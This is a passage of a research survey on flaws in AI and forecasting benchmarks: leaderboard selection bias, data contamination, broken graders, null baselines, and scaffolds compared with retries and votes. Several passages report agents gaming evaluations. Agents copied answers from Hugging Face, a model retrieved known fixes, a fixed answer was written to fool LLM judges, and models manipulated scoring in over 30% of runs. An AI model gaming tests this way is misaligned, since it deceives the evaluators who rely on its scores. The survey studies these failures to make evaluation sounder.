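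Yang and Chen (2026) followed up in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* by calculating how many privately tested versions a published lead could withstand. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them inflates the best score less than testing 27 unrelated models would. Depending on the assumed correlation, a company that tried 27 versions would need the same lead as one that tried 5 to 19 independent models.

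The correlation to use in the formula above is hard to determine even with full data. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. With all the questions pooled, the versions' errors had a correlation of about 0.9. But the overall score gave the two tests equal weight, so the smaller mathematics test caused 91% of its random variation, and the versions' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. By the formula, the bias from picking the best version is more than twice as large with a correlation of 0.46 as with one of 0.9.

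Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. Even with no allowance for private tries, 391 of the leads lacked statistical support. One of the other three would lose its support if the developer had chosen from just three versions. Moving up one place is therefore almost never evidence of progress. The leaderboard may still separate good models from bad ones, since neighbours in a long ranking usually have close scores.

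### Learning from the test set

Developers can overfit a test even more if they use each score to decide what to try next. For example, a developer could submit 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would get about half the questions right, and the best would get about 54%. If the developer then reversed the answers in every set that scored below 50% and took a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the vote would get about 60% right. On new questions, for which the developer has no scores, the vote would be right about half the time because the answers are random.

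*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less information. It shows a new score, rounded, only if an entry beats the team's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Of the 100 random sets, only about five would beat the previous best even with no margin. The developer would learn little about the rest and could not combine them in the same way.

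Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when a team bases each entry on all the earlier feedback. They also tested it on real entries from a Kaggle contest. However, a team may not see a real improvement that is smaller than the margin.

The guarantee also requires a lot of test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows roughly with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many examples. The test set must also grow in proportion to the number of accounts, because a person with ten accounts can collect ten sets of feedback.

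Researchers have overfitted well-known tests less than the theory allows. For years, they had used the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell significantly on both, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order.

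The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If developers had been overfitting the old images, these models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The drop in accuracy is therefore more likely to come from slightly harder images than from overfitting. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public rankings with final rankings on hidden data in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and also found little overfitting.

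These results are reassuring about large tests. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so a model that gets 75% right has a standard error of only 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. An agent benchmark with 100 tasks can have a standard error 25 times as large, so its rankings may change much more on a new set of tasks.

### Contamination in forecasting

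Test answers in a model's training data can also inflate its score. This contamination was rarely a problem for older forecasting methods, because an analyst fits them to the early part of one series and tests them on the rest. But a pretrained network may already have been trained on the later part.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about two dozen, had not been used to train any of the models. The other datasets may still be new to some models, but a fair comparison of all 22 would have to use only those two dozen.

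Datasets are also hard to trace because people rename and modify them. One collection of electricity records appears as "Electricity" in two archives and "ECL" in a third. Some models were trained on a set of Australian electricity data that was used as supposedly unseen test data for others. In documented cases, leaks between training and test data have improved scores by more than 50%.

Information about a test series can leak through related series even if the test series was never in the training data. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model on bus, road and train traffic in Madrid, then used it to forecast metro traffic, which it had not been trained on. The error was 43% lower when the training data included the other series for the test period than when all the series ended before it, because the model had learned what happened in Madrid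 during those weeks.

That was an easy case, because almost all the training series were closely related to the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a small network on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. One version had stock prices up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Both then forecast the S&P 500, which was in neither training set, through the market crash of early 2020. Up to the start of May, the version with later data had an average error about 12% lower and did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two did equally well. The leaked prices made up less than 1% of the training data.

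This was one small network and one unusually large shock. Nobody knows how much such leaks help the large pretrained models on ordinary data.

### Answers found during the test

Agents with internet access can look up the answers during a test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from four of those benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and copied the answer. The researchers also found leaked test data in one scaffold for an airline benchmark and dropped that scaffold from their analysis.

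Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, checked how agents had solved problems on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the software's version history and restricted internet access:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
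| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude's retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14, so Claude could evidently solve many of these problems without looking up the answer. Part of the fall may come from losing legitimate help, such as online manuals. Composer, Cursor's own model, lost more than Claude did. Their order stayed the same, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 19, so the leak had made them look more alike than they were.

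### Remedies from forecasting and their costs

Forecasters have an advantage in preventing leaks because they can test a method on data that did not exist when its developer built it. They can also use rolling test dates, as M6 did, making a new forecast from each successive date. Averaging scores over many dates reduces the effect of an unusual month.

Pretrained models need a stricter rule. Meyer and colleagues argue that every test observation should come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This also prevents leaks through related series. But each new model with more recent training data shortens the usable test period, and a year of quarterly data contains only four values per series. *TimesX*, the benchmark in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), automates the collection of new data to address this.

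*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that testing a pretrained model on later data doesn't remove its familiarity with the field. A model that has learned from years of electricity records may do well on next month's records without having seen them. This is a fair test if a power company wants to know how well the model forecasts electricity, but it doesn't show how the model would do on an unfamiliar kind of series.

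Questions about the future offer the best protection against contamination, but a company that has to choose a model this month can't wait a year for the answers. New bug reports can offer similar protection when testing coding agents. Someone has to collect and check them, though, and if they are harder than the old ones, a lower score doesn't mean that the agent has become worse.

Secret test sets give faster results. The M4 and M5 organisers held back the final part of each series until the teams had submitted their forecasts. But outsiders can't inspect secret tasks for faults like those in the airline tasks that rewarded an empty response. Testers who send the questions to a company's servers also have to trust the company not to train on them. Repeated scoring can still reveal information about a secret test, as in the example with random answers.

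Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on artificial data, which avoids some of these problems. But Google had trained the network partly on other artificial series, and the researchers could not tell whether the test series resembled them. Artificial series may also lack the irregularities of real data.

Even with these methods, researchers can still try several analyses and report only the most favourable one. To prevent this, they can register a plan in advance that fixes the methods, data, error measures and hypotheses. Ebrahim and colleagues did this and recorded every later change. For example, they had planned to run a standard test for comparing forecasts on real data, but dropped it because they had too few forecasts per series for the test to detect a difference. This record lets readers distinguish the planned comparisons from later additions such as the worst-case summary.

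They did not specify in their plan which results would confirm a hypothesis, so the verdicts still depended on judgement. A stricter plan would set these thresholds beforehand. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes its design from an earlier method that fixed in advance how small a difference had to be to count as no difference. That method also compared two samples from the same model. If they appear to differ, the test is too noisy or its standard errors are too small.

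Registration restricts researchers who discover a better analysis halfway through, because they can report it only as exploratory. It also relies on researchers being honest about what they tried before they registered the plan. If a developer runs fifty scaffolds on a benchmark and then registers a plan for the best one, the bias from selecting it remains unless the final test uses new tasks.

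## How the choice of tasks and scoring decides which method wins

Even with fresh tasks and a registered plan, the choice of tasks or scoring can change which method wins. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported five error measures for the first forecasting competition, on the grounds that the right one depends on the situation and on who is choosing. The methods' performance differed, "sometimes considerably", from one measure to another. The organisers also left out a few series on which a method's percentage error exceeded 1,000%, so some methods' worst failures did not count in their averages.

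### Average errors and rare jumps

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week for twenty weeks, except in two weeks when a nearby festival raises sales to 200. A cautious forecaster predicts 100 every week. A bolder one predicts 200 in both festival weeks, but also in three ordinary weeks. Each missed jump costs the shop $500 in lost sales, and each false alarm costs $100 in spoiled stock.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Jumps caught | False alarms | Cost |
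|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every week | 10 | 0 of 2 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 200 in five weeks | 15 | 2 of 2 | 3 | $300 |
| 200 every week | 90 | 2 of 2 | 18 | $1,800 |

The cautious forecast has the lowest average error even though it never predicts a jump. The bold forecast is better than the cautious one whenever a missed jump is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting only the jumps caught would also be a bad measure, because a constant forecast of 200 would get a perfect score.

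Percentage errors favour the cautious forecast even more, because they are measured relative to actual sales, which makes a false alarm a 100% error and a missed jump only a 50% error. The cautious forecast has an average error of 5%, and the bold one 15%. Percentage error was the main measure in the 1982 competition, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, though a 1998 textbook that Makridakis co-wrote warns against it in some circumstances.

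Averaging errors over many series requires further choices. In the data's original units, a 5% error on a series near 10,000 counts five times as much as a 100% error on a series near 100. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* describes a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners most often preferred the root mean squared error, which has this problem.

Scaling the errors solves that problem, but an average still favours a method that does fairly well everywhere over one that excels on one kind of series. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Seeking SOTA* with a deliberately rigged contest for the world's best athlete, in which one of them beats Usain Bolt, Lionel Messi and Magnus Carlsen on a weighted average of running, cricket, football and chess. They compare the winner to large forecasting networks trained on many series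 at once, which can have a low average error but do worse on an unusual series. A company with one important series should therefore look at results for similar series.

### Tasks that suit simple methods

Saqur and colleagues object mainly to the datasets. Research on long-range forecasting relies heavily on nine of them, including records of electricity use, road traffic and the oil temperature of power equipment. Most have strong daily or yearly cycles that continue from the training period into the test period. A linear model can capture a daily cycle by giving weight to the value 24 hours earlier, which leaves little room for a complex network to improve the forecast.

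The compiled errors cover the four power-equipment datasets at four forecast lengths, giving 16 comparisons per model. Plain autoregression, which forecasts with a weighted sum of past values, beat the 2025 network TimeMixer++ in 14 of them and CALF, a 2025 model built on a language model, in all 16. But one version of TTM, a family of small pretrained networks, beat autoregression in 11.

Most of these numbers come from other papers, and they vary depending on who ran the model. For the longest forecasts on one dataset, three runs of the linear model DLinear gave errors of 0.605, 0.743 and 0.839. The table is therefore good evidence that autoregression is competitive, but not good evidence for ranking models with similar scores. Cycles can't explain every success of a simple method. The naive forecast did well on exchange rates, which have no strong cycle, because there is little to predict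 beyond the last value.

Saqur and colleagues want researchers to retire these datasets or add series with sudden breaks, changing volatility and shifting relationships. They also want researchers to test methods separately for each type of forecasting task. Under their proposal, every deep-learning paper would include a naive forecast, tuned classical methods and a simple machine-learning model, all suited to the data. For a series with breaks, one baseline could be a model that switches between regimes. The error measure would reflect the decisions that depend on the forecast, as the cost column does in the shop example.

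NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper in 2025. The area chair wrote that several of the concerns it raised were already familiar and that it had overlooked GIFT-Eval, a large recent benchmark. One reviewer, who favoured acceptance, pointed out that classical methods have trouble with many variables or outside information. These objections don't contradict the results on the existing datasets. But a new collection of datasets would also favour some methods over others. For example, sudden breaks in the data may favour simple methods that adapt quickly.

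The mix of tasks matters just as much for agents. OSWorld tests agents on 361 tasks on a Linux desktop. Epoch AI found that about 15% of them need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. One task, installing an extension in a code editor, takes a single command. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking.

Suppose a terminal-based agent solves 90% of terminal tasks and 50% of the others, while a screen-based agent solves 40% and 55%. The terminal-based agent wins by 56% to 53% if terminal tasks make up 15% of the test, but loses by 52% to 54% if they make up 5%.

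*MCPWorld* (2025) reports that an agent did worse on medium-difficulty tasks in every setup when its command line was removed. The benchmark allows shortcuts by design, so an agent can reach the goal while missing some of the intermediate steps, which are scored separately.

Which agent wins can also depend on whether the score gives credit for partial success. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a harder successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Its leaderboard reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average share of checkpoints passed. Suppose one agent completes 30 of 100 tasks and passes no checkpoints on the rest, while another completes 10 and passes half the checkpoints on each of the others. The first agent leads 30% to 10% on completed tasks but trails 30% to 55% on checkpoints.

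Benchmarks give no credit for some useful behaviour. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reviews 15 agent benchmarks and finds that none treats efficiency as a main score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a software fix works, but not whether the agent asked about an unclear request. A scaffold that prompts the agent to ask could therefore look like useless complexity on that benchmark.

### Testing the benchmark with a null baseline

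An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, so a higher score points to a fault in the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows that the agent completed the task.

The do-nothing agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks scored 6% on its retail tasks. Another agent, which output the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because for some tasks the grader only checked whether the reply contained certain text.

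Benchmarks can reasonably include impossible tasks, as τ-bench does, but the grader has to distinguish an agent that refuses from one that says nothing. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are also impossible, and on those the agent has to state that the task is infeasible.

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into a checklist with three parts:

- **Tasks:** Developers should fix software versions, reset the environment between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and supply a reference solution that completes each task automatically.
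- **Grading:** The grader should accept correct answers in different words and reject a reply that lists every possible answer.
- **Reporting:** Developers should disclose known flaws and statistical uncertainty, and give results for trivial agents and for baselines that don't use AI, such as people.

Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, included a result for anything like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

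Some benchmark faults raised agents' scores, while others lowered them. KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests missed important cases. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Running a reference solution, which should pass every task, can reveal broken tasks that a do-nothing agent would miss.

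A null baseline may need to be written to exploit the scoring, rather than just being an empty reply. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested benchmarks in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. It used the same answer for every question, unrelated to the questions and written to fool the judge. That answer got an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for answer length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

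### Audits of agent benchmarks in 2026

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool that searches for ways to exploit benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The team counted 219 flaws, such as poor separation between agent and grader. One of them let the tool pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. A year earlier, Zhu and colleagues had used a manual checklist and found no vulnerabilities in that benchmark's implementation.

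These results show what the graders would accept, so they don't prove that published scores are wrong. But some agents do exploit such flaws. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The same tool searched for the flaws and tested the repairs, so a different attacker might find more.

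In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong for 23 of the 150 attempts (15.3%). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was broken.

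The errors varied by benchmark. On WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, the grader rejected correct work in 5 of 23 cases. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 tasks were broken. In one of them, a search engine failed and a second one required the agent to prove it was human. One OSWorld task required information about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WorkArena, which checks records in business software, the reviewers found no incorrect grades in 24 cases.

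Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so they can't say how many recorded successes were wrong. Grading mistakes that affect all agents equally would mostly leave the ranking unchanged. But a grader that checks for the usual solution will probably penalise an agent that finds an unusual one, and this could rank an inventive design below a simple one.

A grader may also wrongly assume that the agent's tools worked. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, checks the agent's request to change a record but not the record itself afterwards. An agent could therefore pass even if the tool failed to make the change.

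### Why a simple baseline may do well

When a simple baseline matches a complex method, the task may be easy, the scoring may be faulty, or the complex method may be poor. Checking the scoring first makes sense, because a faulty score is little use for judging either the task or the method.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | A null baseline scores well, reviewers find that the simple baseline's "successes" did not complete the task, or a correct reference solution fails |
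| Easy task | The simple baseline's successes hold up under review, and people and other methods also score near the maximum |
| Poor complex method | The simple baseline's successes hold up, but people or another method score much higher than the complex method |

Dong and colleagues diagnosed the agent only after confirming that it had failed. Most of the 122 confirmed failures came from bad planning or from not checking the results of an action. Fewer came from errors in carrying out a sound plan, such as clicking the wrong button.

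Evaluators can learn from an agent's logs why it got the score it did. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the right information. If a simpler agent ignored the instruction and scored higher, this would not show that its design was better.

A simple baseline can win for more than one reason. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the scoring was faulty, but the GPT-4o agent also did badly. It scored lower than an agent that did nothing, so it must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by leaving the database alone.

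A forecasting task can also be so unpredictable that no method can do much better than a simple baseline, as with share returns in the M6 competition. All methods then score close to the null baseline, whereas on an easy task many score close to perfect.

### Benchmarks that favour simple methods but reflect real use

A benchmark on which simple methods do well may still represent what people need. Epoch AI judged OSWorld's tasks representative of practical work, even though almost half of them require little or no use of a graphical interface. A company that wants the gaps in a spreadsheet filled doesn't care whether the agent clicks on cells or runs a script. A power company has to forecast seasonal demand, so a benchmark without seasonal series would be less useful to it. If a simple method does well on the kind of tasks a company needs done, the company can probably use it.

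Realism is a good reason to keep these tasks, but it doesn't support claims about abilities the tasks don't require. A high score on OSWorld shows that an agent can complete simple office tasks, but it may not show that the agent is good at using a graphical interface. Safety benchmarks have the same problem when their scores mostly track general capability. Realism also doesn't excuse faulty grading. A customer with a non-refundable ticket needs an explanation, so an empty reply shouldn't pass.

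Evaluators can keep the easy tasks but report them separately from the hard ones. A single average, even over a representative set of tasks, can hide the rare cases where someone would want the complex method, such as the festival weeks in the shop example.

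## Agent scaffolds compared with retries and votes at equal cost

Even when the tasks and the grading are sound, a scaffold can beat a plain call to the same model just by spending more. A planner, a critic and a memory each need their own calls, and the later calls cost more because the model has to read what the earlier ones produced. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the price of a debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. With K agents and T rounds,

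plain calls with the same token cost = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a plain call. If the answers are as long as the question, r is 0.5, and a debate among five agents over three rounds uses as many tokens as 35 plain calls. A developer who compares this debate with one plain call learns little about whether debating helps.

### Retries and votes

The simplest way to spend the same budget is to try again. Suppose a reliable checker shows whether an attempt worked, and the agent stops at its first success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

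chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 40% of single attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding within five. It makes only 2.3 attempts on average, because it stops at the first success.

Without a checker, the model can answer several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a vote of five is right when at least three of the answers are:

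10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, five independent attempts with a reliable checker would succeed about 99% of the time, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts depends on recognising a good one.

Both calculations assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If it solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never, its average is also 40%, but five attempts raise it only to 50%. Voting can also lower accuracy, because it favors the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest averages 60%, and a vote of five lowers this to 58%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 samples per problem on a set of mathematics problems. On many of them, the model found the correct answer, but too rarely for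 it to win a vote.

Voting also helps only when the sampled answers differ. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that newer models answer many questions correctly on the first attempt, so further samples are nearly identical and add no information. A plain vote counts matching answers, so it can't be used on essays or software patches.

The retry formula fails when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 40% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones. If the agent submits the first answer the checker accepts, its accuracy can't exceed

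(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.47) ≈ 56%

however often it tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the source of this example, shows that checking each answer many times can make matters worse. Here 60% of the wrong answers fool the checker three times out of four, so a majority of many checks accepts all of these, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

Code is usually checked with tests, which can pass a faulty program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and that on the remaining hard tasks, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong program does harm, extra attempts soon help less and then do more harm than good.

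Some systems use a detector instead of a checker, and retry the answers it flags as suspicious. If 60% of the flagged answers are wrong, and a retry fixes 20% of those but spoils 40% of the correct ones, then retrying 100 flagged answers fixes 12 and spoils 16. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), the best policy of this kind raised accuracy on 1,319 questions from 27.8% to 29.0%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

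### Accuracy plotted against cost

The argument that agent evaluations must control for cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024). They re-ran three well-known coding agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three agents run their code on example tests supplied with each problem. If the code fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores other solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again.

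Kapoor and colleagues gave the same example tests to three simple baselines. "Retry" called the model up to five times until its code passed. "Warming" also gradually raised the temperature to make the attempts more varied. "Escalation" began with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure. Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The researchers knew of no paper that had compared a new agent design with any of these baselines on HumanEval.

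They plotted each system's accuracy against its cost and drew a frontier through the best trade-offs. Suppose one method solves 50% of tasks at 10 cents per task and another solves 70% at 50 cents. A developer who randomly sends half the tasks to each method will solve 60% at 30 cents, on average. A scaffold that solves 58% at 30 cents is therefore not worth using, even though neither method alone is both cheaper and more accurate than the scaffold.

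The experiment showed that planning and reflection were not worth their cost on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it did not show whether they would be worth it on harder programming tasks.

Since then, researchers have made many comparisons at matched budgets, some on long interactive tasks, and have had to decide which budget to match. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens (those a model uses to reason before it answers), total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and uses of outside tools. A team of agents working in parallel may save time while costing more money. Matching all six exactly is impractical but often unnecessary. If a baseline does as well as the scaffold with no more resources, that rules out a benefit from the design. Researchers can credit the design with a gain only if the scaffold beats a baseline that had at least as many resources.

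People who propose new systems have changed their practice less. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons between teams of agents and single agents still rarely control for the number of calls, retries or total cost.

### Evolving programs and scaffolds

Code evolution uses a language model to improve a program over many generations. The system keeps earlier programs, selects promising and varied ones, and asks the model to modify or combine them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds this way.

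*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two methods much simpler than code evolution. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs separately and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a few chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors, then asks for another batch, and repeats this for several generations. Both methods need a checker that can score every program.

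They first tried nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and gave each method $20 per problem and models from the same family. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results show that the methods are close but not that sequential sampling is better. AlphaEvolve's published result was still far ahead on one problem, where it found 593 spheres that touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions and the baselines found 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its design may not explain the gap.

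How the researchers posed a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, where lower is better, the best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then let the programs search a larger class of functions and rewrote the formula to avoid numerical errors. None of the search methods could have made these changes, but with them ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

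Hints in the prompt also affected the results. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found its best known solution in all three runs with its usual expert prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The expert prompt made both baselines worse. Whoever wrote it had probably tuned it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, so giving every method the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either.

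The researchers also had three automatic methods design scaffolds for questions from the AIME mathematics contest: ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling. A scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. Each method chose the scaffold that scored highest on 30 questions from the 2024 contest, each run three times, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 contest. All three scaffolds scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 contest, while plain votes of five or ten answers dropped only about 5 points, and all three scored below the votes. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers re-ran them ten times on the 2024 questions, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

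A better selection procedure fixed this. Gideoni and colleagues took the most promising scaffolds from independent sampling, retested them with more repetitions and chose again. The new choice, which they had missed the first time because of noise, held up on the 2025 contest but did only about as well as a vote of ten.

Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method. On ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. The researchers had to add a debugging step to both baselines because almost none of the first-draft Kaggle programs ran, so feedback from errors was evidently worth the added complexity.

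All these tests used modest budgets. But George Tsoukalas and colleagues later spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving open mathematical theorems, and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve.

### Remembering failures

Reflexion adds memory to retries. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. To test whether the notes help, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared memory methods with an agent that retries without memory. The comparison used MiniWoB, a set of small tasks on web pages, and WebShop, where an agent must buy a product that fits a description. Every method shared the same first attempt and had up to five more. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

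| Test and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 | 61 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 56 |
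| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 | 58 |

Each of the three existing methods beat plain retry in some settings and lost to it in others. Reflexion gained 16 points on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano and lost 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE are designed to carry lessons from one task to the next, but here they could learn only from failures on the same task, which put them at a disadvantage.

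An agent that misdiagnoses its failure can do worse than one that makes no diagnosis. In one WebShop task, Reflexion's note misled the agent through all six attempts, while the agent without memory tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Bai and colleagues also varied how often the agent saw its notes in AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw the notes, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the program hid them a quarter of the time.

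VEX² has the model list several possible strategies after a failure and plan how to divide the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retry in all six settings, by a statistically significant margin in four. This is some of the better evidence that a more elaborate scaffold can help, though it comes from the method's inventors. Each method also got the same number of attempts rather than the same number of tokens. Writing notes or plans takes extra calls, so plain retry might have closed part of the gap with a seventh or eighth attempt.

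### Debate against voting

A debate begins with several independent answers, so a researcher can stop it there and count the votes. *Debate or Vote* (2025) uses this to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's average of its results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the five opening answers 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points above a single answer but about 3 points below the vote, so the discussion added expense and lowered accuracy.

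A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability 0.3, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability 0.1. If 60% of the agents start out right, 12% of all agents correct their answers in the first round and 6% abandon right ones, so accuracy rises. If 80% start out right, 6% correct their answers and 8% abandon right ones, so accuracy falls. Accuracy stays the same if 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, start out right.

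Agents that copy each other also lose the independence that makes a vote useful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a three-round debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. All five copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate was right on 56.7% of questions. A vote among 16 answers scored about 58% with fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

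*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite result on MMLU-Pro. With similar compute, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which one layer of models reads and combines the answers of another, beat it by 2.7. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, mixture-of-agents did 7 points worse than voting, but all the answers came from a single small model, which may not be good at judging other answers. The study that favoured discussion matched compute less strictly, by comparing points on a plot. The effect of discussion seems small enough that choices like these determine whether it helps or hurts.

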